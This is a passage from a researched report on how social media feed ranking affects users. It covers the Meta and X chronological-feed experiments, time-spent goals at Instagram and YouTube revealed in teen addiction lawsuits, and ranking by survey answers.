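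People used the chronological feed much less. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the research team's summary from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that participants with the usual ranking spent 73% more time than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced participants' time by about a fifth compared with the usual ranking.

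On Facebook, the chronological feed had 43% fewer uncivil posts, which had made up about 3.2% of what participants saw. It also had 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, which would raise the untrustworthy share from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%. On Instagram, untrustworthy content rose by 22.1% and incivility did not fall. One likely reason Facebook's ranking showed less untrustworthy content is that it demoted low-quality posts, which a chronological feed doesn't do.

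The researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, polarization over issues or affective polarization (how much more warmly people feel towards their own political side than towards the other) after three months of a chronological feed. They had hypothesized that the feed would reduce polarization over issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

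Other experiments in the same project also changed the feed without measurably changing political attitudes. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and untrustworthy content by 30.6%, but people knew less about the news as a result, because reliable outlets also reach readers through reshares. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.

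### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

In 2024 Bagchi, Grabowicz and colleagues challenged the chronological-feed study in a letter to *Science*, which had published it. University College Dublin, where Grabowicz now works, says that from about the start of November 2020 Meta made 63 "break glass" changes to Facebook's news feed to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news around the election. Based on those dates, the changes overlapped with more than half of the experiment. Grabowicz told Courthouse News that the study gave a questionable impression of how well Facebook's standard algorithm stops misinformation.

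Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but Facebook's emergency measures altered the ranked feed for much of the study. Some of the 68.8% difference in untrustworthy content may therefore come from those measures. With the normal ranking, the gap could have been smaller or even reversed.

It is less clear how the objection affects the finding on attitudes. A normal feed might have contained more untrustworthy news and so had effects that this study could not detect. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, published by Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues in July 2026, reports another experiment from the project. For three months around the election, the researchers removed posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed,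 according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The outcomes included belief in false claims, polarization and trust in the media. This makes it less likely that the emergency measures hid a large effect, although the new experiment covered the same unusual period.

Critics also object to how the project worked. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, addressed to two of its researchers, criticizes the original publications for not explicitly mentioning the emergency measures and argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate. The academics had the final say over what they wrote, and Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons. But these safeguards did not stop Meta from changing the comparison feed partway through. A company that knows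 what researchers plan to measure could make such a change to improve its image. Meta had another obvious motive during a tense election, though, and Grabowicz himself applauded the stricter feed.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli and colleagues worked without Twitter's cooperation and asked the narrower question of which tweets the ranking selected and what users thought of them. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

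The table gives some of the differences between the ranked and chronological tweets, measured in standard deviations of each outcome in the chronological feed. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Ranked tweets compared with chronological ones | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
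| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). They also felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected more happiness but less anger, sadness and anxiety, because Twitter tested its ranking on whether people came back.

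Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time with the ranked feed, but users rated its tweets only slightly higher overall than those in the unranked feed, and rated its political tweets lower. At least for political content, this is direct evidence of the gap between behaviour and stated preference that the models in the previous section predict.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third timeline from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and kept the top ten. This timeline had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked timeline, and left readers happier.

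Ranking by what people said they wanted reduced hostility mostly because people rejected the other side's tweets. Attacks on the reader's own side became less common, but attacks on the other side remained about as common. This kind of ranking could therefore make political feeds both calmer and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. The test may understate what a platform could do, because it had only 20 tweets to choose from, about half of them picked for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if the pool contained more of them.

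The study's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in a national survey. The study also measured people's feelings straight after they read a tweet, and those feelings may fade within the hour. Its main finding about content has some independent support. An audit by Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), which Milli and colleagues cite, also found that Twitter's ranking selected more emotional tweets than a chronological feed did.

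### Switching X's ranking on and off

The Meta experiment took ranking away from users. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested adding it, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. Of the active US users recruited by the polling company YouGov, 76% were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 85% of whom said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

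| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
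| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on made people's opinions more conservative. It raised the share who considered the Trump investigations unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 10.2). Views of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, became less favourable by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (0.04 to 0.21). The lower ends of these intervals are close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than the estimates.

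Switching the ranking off did not reverse the shift. An exact reversal would have moved the index by −0.12, but the estimated change was +0.02 and not statistically significant. The sample was large enough to reveal a reversal. About three times as many participants had started on the ranked feed as on the chronological one, so the effect of switching the ranking off was estimated more precisely than the effect of switching it on. The result is nearly three standard errors from an exact reversal, given the published uncertainty in both estimates.

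In every row of the table, people who stayed on the chronological feed have the lowest figure, and the other three groups are fairly close together. This pattern fits an effect that begins when people first use the ranking and then lasts. But only the comparisons between people who started on the same feed are randomised. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they could not rule out unmeasured differences, such as a stronger desire for control.

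Neither switch had a significant effect on affective polarization, party loyalty or wellbeing. The shifts in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their ranked and chronological feeds. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the liberal share was only one percentage point higher in the ranked feed. Political activists accounted for 21.5% of posts in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the ranked one, while news organisations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%.

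These figures cannot show why conservative posts did better. The posts may have drawn more engagement, or something else in the system may have favoured them. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend partly on what a platform's owner wants. Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022 cannot be the whole explanation, because Huszár and colleagues (2022) found that Twitter's ranking had favoured right-wing content years earlier.

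### Why the feed changes more readily than opinions

The Meta and X experiments both found no effect on how people felt about the two parties, but their results differ on narrower opinions about issues in the news. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that these opinions may shift more quickly than political identities, which could take much longer than a few weeks to change. Some feed changes can still affect feelings about the parties, known as affective polarization, within days. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X in 2024 that changed these feelings by moving hostile political posts up or down.

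A large percentage change in the feed can also be a small change in what someone sees in a week. Political posts made up 13.5% of Facebook feeds, so an increase of 15.2% adds about two political posts per hundred. Joshua Tucker and Talia Jomini Stroud, who led the academic side of the Meta project, suggested that three months may be too short, that people have other sources of information, or that the platforms had existed for so long that they had already had their effect.

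The X experiment supports the last of these explanations and reveals a mechanism. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. The share of posts from conservative accounts that their chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, was 9.0 percentage points (60%) higher than for people who had never switched. Switching the ranking off does not unfollow these accounts, so their posts continue to appear.

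This could explain why taking ranking away from Facebook users in 2020 had no detectable effect on their opinions. They had probably used the ranked feed for years, and it may have influenced whom they followed. No one has tested this on Facebook by giving its ranking to people who had not used it before, so it remains a hypothesis there. If it is correct, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one understates the influence of ranking, because ranking has already partly shaped the chronological feed.

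Experiments in which people leave a platform use a different baseline again, since participants also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving reduced participants' reported net votes for Trump, but the result did not meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments measure the effect of social media as a whole, including friends' posts and the time it takes up, so they can't show how much of that effect comes from ranking.

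### Harms that these experiments can and cannot detect

Experiments of this kind can reliably detect changes in what people see, how long they stay and how they feel about individual posts. With thousands of participants, they can also detect fairly small average changes in opinion over weeks or months. They are much worse at detecting harms that fall on a few people. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw, but about 60% of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5% of users saw from pages and groups.

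If removing those sources changed the beliefs of that 2.5% by half a standard deviation and had no effect on anyone else, the average change would be 0.0125 standard deviations, less than the standard error of a simple comparison between two groups of 8,000. Researchers can test the heaviest users separately, as this team did without finding any change. But if the sample resembled the wider population, it would contain only about 400 people from the top 2.5%. A comparison between two groups of 200 would reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, over twice the shift measured on X.

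Survey averages also miss rare events, such as acts of violence. Neither they nor A/B tests capture harm to people who don't use the service. Results can also become outdated because platforms keep changing their ranking. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes one such change after the Meta experiments.

The largest gap in the evidence is probably how ranking affects what creators produce, such as the shift to negative campaigning that European parties described to Facebook. These effects reach both groups, as in an ordinary A/B test, so comparing the groups doesn't capture them. Milli and colleagues note that the long-term effect of ranking on anger and partisanship in posts may therefore be larger than the difference they measured between two feeds on the same day. To measure it, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole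 communities at once, so that both authors and readers were under the new formula.

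## Time-spent goals, compulsive use and teenagers

The experiments described so far studied adults. For teenagers, much of the evidence comes from lawsuits in which American families, school districts and states accuse Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, of building products that children use compulsively. The companies deny this. The lawsuits have made internal documents public and led executives to testify under oath.

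### How a time-spent goal works

Under a time-spent goal such as YouTube's billion-hour goal, leaders set a target and a date, managers judge teams by their progress towards the target, and teams test whether new features help meet it.

The time someone spends on an app each day is the number of visits multiplied by their average length. Notifications increase the number of visits. Autoplay, which starts another video unless the viewer stops it, and infinite scroll, which loads more posts before the user reaches the end, make visits longer. Both remove a point where the user might have decided to leave. In an A/B test judged by time spent, the extra minutes count as a gain, and a reminder that gets users to stop scrolling counts as a loss.

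Even a modest target for time spent can take many changes that each add a little. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026), in *Takeaways*, describe a 2022 Instagram document with "milestones" for average daily use, rising 15% from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. If each change added 0.2%, the smallest gain YouTube's engineers looked for, Instagram would need about 70 of them. For one user, six more minutes a day add up to about 36 hours a year.

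### Did Meta drop its time goals?

In emails from 2014 and 2015, Zuckerberg set out aims to increase time spent by double-digit percentages, according to Cyprus Mail's *Zuckerberg says Meta no longer designs apps to maximize screentime* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg's Courtroom Reckoning* (Block and Sulkin, 2026) reported that Adam Mosseri, who has run Instagram since 2018, once made the total time teenagers spent on the app a company goal. WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) mentions a document from more than ten years ago with a goal of increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, which has a minimum age of 13. Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context.

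He does not dispute that Meta had such goals. In a deposition recorded in 2025, he said time spent was "one of the major engagement goals" until sometime in 2017, and that the company had focused on other metrics since. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reported that he conceded the early goals had covered teenagers' time. The dates matter because he told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximizing time, and the old emails don't contradict a statement about what the company was doing ten years later.

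The 2022 milestones are harder to reconcile with it. In court in February 2026, Zuckerberg denied that they were goals and said they were what the company would expect to see if it did good work. Daily Journal reported that he described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable. In another document, Mosseri, who ran Instagram, wrote that its short-video feature, Reels, had driven time spent to record highs, and that his own "stretch goal" was to get on track to pass TikTok on that measure. Instagram launched Reels in 2020, so he must have written this after the change that Zuckerberg dates to 2017.

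A forecast becomes a target when staff are held accountable for missing it. Press accounts of Instagram's time-spent milestones do not show whether the company judged staff by them. Even a company with no formal target for time spent can be constrained by it if managers reject changes that reduce it.

Zuckerberg's defence rests on the inference examined earlier, which he called a "basic assumption", that people will use something more if it is valuable (Fortune, 2026). He also denied that more time is better for Meta regardless of the harm users encounter, arguing that people who have a bad experience have little reason to stay. Kleinberg's model only partly supports this defence, because users in it can lose much of the benefit before they leave.

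### The cost of a reminder

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, gave evidence of this kind of constraint in August 2026, in a federal trial that four states brought against Meta in Oakland, California. Meta later settled with nearly every state. Volichenko's team wanted to turn on by default, for younger teenagers, a feature called "Take a Break" that prompts users to stop after a long stretch of scrolling, but managers refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," he told the court, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*. Those metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products.

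Volichenko is one former employee, and he left because he felt the company did not share his values. But he was describing a decision about his own team's work, made years after Meta says it stopped pursuing time spent. That decision also resembles the Facebook decisions described earlier, in which managers weakened or refused changes that reduced sessions or MSI.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* that, according to internal documents, only 1.8% of teenagers used the Take a Break reminder. Meta had said in a public blog post that more than 90% of users who turned it on kept it on. Both figures can be true because the second covers only people who turned the reminder on. Of every 1,000 teenagers, about 18 turned it on, perhaps 16 or 17 of them kept it on, and 982 never used it. A parent who read only the blog post would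 not have known how few teenagers used the reminder.

Mosseri confirmed that Meta had not told parents or the public how few teenagers used the feature. He said it had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and objected to the focus on one of many features the company had launched and tried to improve. Meta made the reminder the default for teenagers in late 2024, a year after the states sued.

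A hypothetical example shows why the default mattered so much for time spent. Suppose the reminder cuts the time of anyone who has it on by 5%. With 1.8% of teenagers using it, teenagers' total time falls by 0.09%, less than half of what one successful change at YouTube might add. If the reminder is on by default and 90% leave it on, their total time falls by 4.5%, which would cancel more than 20 such changes. A company that protects time spent loses little from a safety feature that few people find, but has a reason to resist a version that would reach most of them.

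### What staff wrote about compulsive use

In January 2026 the federal court unsealed parts of many exhibits. The table draws on a list of them in The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026). The group campaigns for tighter regulation and chose the passages it quotes. The court also left large parts of some documents blacked out.

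| Date | Company | Document | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | YouTube | Slides on autoplay, author unnamed | Limiting autoplay at night could save sleep | Staff analysis |
| August–September 2019 | Meta | Slides on a study of teenagers, author unnamed | Teenagers described feeling unable to stop using Instagram | Research finding |
| September 2020 | Meta | Messages between employees | One called Instagram "a drug" | Private opinion |
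| September 2021 | TikTok | Wellbeing strategy, author unnamed | Compulsive use was "rampant", and users needed better tools | Strategy paper, adoption unclear |
| September 2021 | YouTube | Slides with comments, authors unnamed | The company did not seem to be measuring wellbeing | Staff discussion |
| February 2023 | YouTube | Emails among staff, including product director James Beser | YouTube had set goals for teenagers' "fun, engagement, and responsibility" | Describes company goals |

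Only the 2023 emails describe a goal that a company had adopted, and that goal covered responsibility as well as engagement. The other documents are good evidence that staff thought some young people had trouble stopping, but they don't establish how many did. TikTok's strategy paper uses the word "rampant" to argue for better tools, and the published extract gives no figure.

Second-hand accounts of these documents can also get basic facts wrong. Common Dreams (2026) says a memo about winning teenagers by bringing them in as "tweens" came from YouTube, but WSKG identifies it as a 2018 Meta document that a lawyer presented to Zuckerberg.

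TikTok's own tests suggest that a prompt at a daily time limit does little to reduce teenagers' use. In October 2024 NPR reported on redacted passages of Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok that had become readable. After TikTok introduced the prompt, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A project manager had written that reducing time spent was not the aim, and one measure of success was whether media coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint relied on selective quotation and outdated documents.

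YouTube went further in August 2021, three and a half years after the slides on sleep, when it turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17 and turned break and bedtime reminders on. According to an undated draft on teenagers' wellbeing, also among the exhibits, staff did not know whether the reminders worked. The draft lists long, unintentional use that displaces sleep or time with friends as one of the two biggest problems for teenagers on the site. The other, which is a matter of ranking, was recommendations of low-quality videos that could make unhealthy beliefs or behaviour seem normal.

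### Béjar's survey and Meta's published figures

Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who returned as a consultant on Instagram's wellbeing work from 2019 to 2021, described another gap between internal and published figures. He told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that, in an Instagram survey, roughly one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. He had sent such findings to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021.

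Meta's public reports used a measure called prevalence, the share of all views that go to rule-breaking posts. Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06% in the third quarter of 2021. Even at 0.05%, a teenager who sees 300 posts a day would see about one bullying post a week. Prevalence may miss a cruel remark that breaks no rule, or an advance in a private message.

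Béjar wanted Meta to publish what young people said had happened to them and to set goals for reducing it. Meta answered that surveys like this one had already led it to add features, such as warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment. The survey relied on teenagers' memories and their judgment of what was unwanted. It wasn't designed to find causes, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from ranking rather than from other causes, such as settings that let strangers send messages.

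### The Los Angeles trial

A 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley, or K.G.M. in court papers, brought the first of the personal injury cases to reach a jury. She had started watching YouTube at 6 and using Instagram at 9, and said that compulsive use had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Both sides treated the case as a bellwether, a test that helps lawyers estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth.

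Her lawyers built the case on the platforms' design because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. They argued that autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and similar features had harmed her, regardless of which videos and posts she saw. Meta's lawyer told the jury that her health records pointed to a troubled childhood and that social media had been a creative outlet for her.

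On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and found that this negligence had harmed her. It also found that they knew of the risks to minors and had failed to warn users adequately, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, because it found "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making Meta's share $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. The jurors were not unanimous, but California does not require unanimity in civil cases.

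The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. That case concerned misleading statements about safety and children's exposure to sexual exploitation, so it bears less on engagement as an objective.

In June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and YouTube a new trial. She held that Section 230 does not cover the companies' design choices and noted that jurors had been told repeatedly to ignore content. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. She was ruling on whether the jury had enough evidence for its conclusion, not on whether she agreed with it. Meta called the design-based theory an improper way around Section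 230 and the First Amendment. Google, which owns YouTube, said after the verdict that YouTube was a streaming platform, not a social media site. Both companies appealed in July, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

The line between design and content is easiest to draw for a feature such as infinite scroll, which works the same way whatever the posts contain. But even infinite scroll would not keep people on a feed for long if they had no interest in the posts. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology site Techdirt, argues that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions about other people's content as product defects. His objection is strongest against claims about ranking, because a recommender system's purpose is to choose content. Kaley's lawyers included algorithmic recommendations among the harmful features, but the jury did not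 say in its verdict how much of the harm it attributed to them, or whether a feed with a different objective would also have harmed her.

No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen settled with all four companies. A trial of claims by two girls, known as S.J. and K.D.B., reached jury selection in October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled, Meta followed, and Snap settled on 2 November (Novak Jones, 2026, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*). The next test cases should start in March 2027.

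The settlement terms are confidential. The figure in Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* comes from a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that also put the number of pending cases at about 9,800. Experts told Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, that the companies doubt their chances with juries. In a statement carried by The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), Meta said that settlements are a normal part of testing such cases and that it stands by its record. A settlement does not establish what happened or who was at fault, and a company may settle to avoid the publicity of a trial it could win.

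### Is it addiction, and does it harm teenagers in general?

In his deposition, Zuckerberg objected to the word "addictive" and said people use it colloquially. Psychologists disagree about the word too. Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, describes both positions in a newsletter quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026). Some researchers think compulsive use is similar enough to addiction to justify the diagnosis, because it can involve loss of control and continued use despite harm. Others reply that the studies depend on self-reports, that other teams have not replicated the findings, and that many heavy users have no serious impairment apart from problems they already had. Nesi would reserve the term for the small number of people who cannot stop even though their use seriously damages their lives. She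 thinks this narrower claim makes a stronger case for holding platforms accountable.

Whether social media harms teenagers' mental health is a separate question from whether they use it compulsively, since a habit can be hard to break and do little damage. Meta often cites the National Academies of Sciences, which concluded in 2023 that existing research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. That conclusion describes the state of the evidence and does not establish that social media is safe.

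Most of the evidence linking technology use to teenagers' wellbeing is correlational. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, in *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing, a very weak correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied that combining all types of technology use hides a considerably stronger association between social media and poor mental health in girls.

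Neither result shows which way the effect runs, because unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more. Meta's staff faced the same problem. According to a February 2018 document on The Tech Oversight Project's list, Facebook use was associated with lower wellbeing in the company's data, but the relationship reversed when staff looked at it over time.

The evidence of cause and effect is better for adults. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times from 2004. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small effect. In an experiment before the 2020 US election, leaving Facebook for six weeks also had a small effect, improving people's reported emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations relative to a control group. Leaving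 Instagram improved it by 0.04.

Meta began its own study of this type, Project Mercury, in 2019. According to Particle's *Unsealed Filing Alleges Meta Hid Evidence of Youth Harms*, the plaintiffs say Meta stopped it after pilot results showed less depression, anxiety and loneliness among people who paused their use of Facebook. Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants who know they are taking a break may expect to feel better, which is a weakness in such studies, but Meta could have tried to correct for it and continued.

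None of these studies isolates the effect of the ranking objective, since people who leave a platform give up much more than its ranking. The college study suggests that ranking was not the main cause, because Facebook had already spread to most colleges when it introduced News Feed in September 2006. The experiment on X changed only the feed and found no significant effect on wellbeing, but its participants were not teenagers. No published experiment appears to have assigned teenagers to feeds with different objectives and measured their mental health.

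The verdict in Los Angeles does not fill that gap. The jury had to decide whether it was more likely than not that two companies' negligence had harmed one woman, whose lawyers had picked her case from a very large number. Her experience is weak evidence of how common such harm is. Small average effects do not refute her claim, because they can hide serious harm to a few people. In a country with 20 million teenage users, harm to one in a hundred would affect 200,000 people.

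## Ranking by what users say they want

A platform that doubts whether clicks and time spent show what people want can ask users directly. Nobody could answer a question about every post, so platforms usually survey a small sample of users and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. The prediction then becomes another term in the value model.

The fullest public account of this method is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024). It summarises a day-long workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven large platforms, and checks their statements against public evidence. Five of the seven platforms said they already used surveys about individual items.

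### From a survey answer to a place in the feed

The platform first picks a small random share of the posts people have just seen and asks a question about each, such as "Is this post worth your time?" A small group of very active users produces most likes and comments, but random selection lets the survey also reach people who rarely like or comment. The survey can also clarify why someone liked a post, since a person who likes a photograph of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress.

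Each answer then becomes a row of training data, just as a click does. From these rows, a model learns to estimate the chance that a user would say yes if asked. Finally, the platform adds the estimate to the score:

S = E + w · q

Here E is the engagement score from the existing value model, q is the predicted probability that this user would call the post worth their time, and w is the weight on that prediction.

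Post A, the provocation from the start of this report, scored 0.575 under Twitter's 2023 weights, and post B, the pleasant photograph, scored 0.385. We now add post C, a careful article about the town budget that few people like or reply to. The values of q and C's engagement score are invented.

| | E | q | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 | Score if w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (provocation) | 0.575 | 30% | 0.725 | 0.875 | 1.175 |
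| Post B (photograph) | 0.385 | 55% | 0.660 | 0.935 | 1.485 |
| Post C (budget article) | 0.100 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1.700 |

With a weight of 0.5, the provocation stays on top. With a weight of 1 the photograph leads, and with a weight of 2 the article does. Users' answers determine q but give no information about w. If the company uses A/B tests to pick the w that produces the most time in the app, w may end up close to zero. If it prefers the article, it has to decide how many replies and minutes it will give up to show people more posts they call worthwhile.

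### Problems with the answers

Most people ignore survey questions. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 viewers of a post whether it was worth their time, 50 reply, and 40 of those say yes. The approval rate among those who replied is 80%, but if only half of the other 950 would have said yes, the true rate is 51.5%. The platform can correct for differences it can observe, for instance by giving more weight to answers from an under-represented age group, but it can't easily do so if satisfied viewers are more likely to reply.

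People who do answer often give high ratings. Workshop participants said it was hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has tried a scale with one unfavourable option, "not good", and four favourable ones, the highest being "absolutely outstanding". This separates mild approval from enthusiasm, but people can still rate a documentary highly because they would like to be someone who enjoys documentaries.

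Wording also changes the results. Participants had found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and asking whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that staff can exploit this by trying different wordings until an innocuous question justifies a more controversial demotion. They add that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey mainly added users' support to a decision staff had already made.

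Survey answers are also scarce, because each question takes up space in the feed and can annoy the user. A large service such as YouTube can collect millions a week, but a small one may not get enough to train a model. Even at large companies, the same model can work well on cat pictures and badly on politics. Platforms often train the model partly on engagement data, so it may partly relearn the click patterns it was supposed to correct.

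One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Such predictions are nearly useless for guessing what one person will say about one post, but a ranking only needs the posts at the top to be better on average. If predictions and answers are both normally distributed, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would receive answers about half a standard deviation above average, compared with about 2.7 standard deviations for a perfect model.

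### Losing use now and gaining it later

The workshop's strongest evidence supports ranking by engagement. Several platforms had kept some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to stay. In a long-running Twitter test that began in 2016, users on the mostly chronological feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In practice, most platforms therefore have to decide what to add to engagement, or how far to reduce its weight.

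Participants generally found that actions requiring effort or intention better predicted whether a user would stay. A long comment was a better sign than a short one, and bookmarking a post or following its author was better than a click. But users can put effort into responding to a post without approving of it, as Facebook's points for "significant" comments showed.

Platforms also use quality scores, which rate an item the same for every viewer. A score might measure how much a headline resembles clickbait or how likely a post is to be spam. Facebook tested these scores by removing many of them from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else, according to a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz that Cunningham and colleagues cite. YouTube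 also saw an initial loss before it benefited from demoting tabloid-style videos.

Facebook's long-running experiment with notifications followed a similar course. In a 2022 post, *Notifications: why less is more*, the company's analysts reported that people who received far fewer notifications used the app less at first, but that over about a year the loss disappeared and both use and satisfaction improved. In a separate Instagram project, Meta (2022) used a model to find the notifications that would change what a user did, since many people would have opened the app anyway. Meta sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Both accounts come from the company, which has more reason to publish successful experiments than failed ones.

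The evidence that surveys increase retention is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention but that other survey models didn't, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this effect. The evidence that surveys change what people see is better. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, adding predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

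Surveys about the service as a whole are harder to use. The switch to MSI was one of Facebook's largest ranking changes, yet in a 2018 test it increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. An internal document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A company that launches only changes that significantly raise overall satisfaction will therefore reject many that users would have liked.

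### What retention leaves out

Retention is the measure of success in most of these findings. It is also a form of engagement, because it records what people do, but over months rather than seconds. The longer period is an advantage because a platform that wears its users out will eventually lose them, as in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

People also come back out of habit, as the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed. A feature that builds a habit can therefore raise retention even if users gain nothing from it. Someone who opens an app every day to read her sister's messages looks the same in the data as someone who opens it without thinking whenever she waits in a queue.

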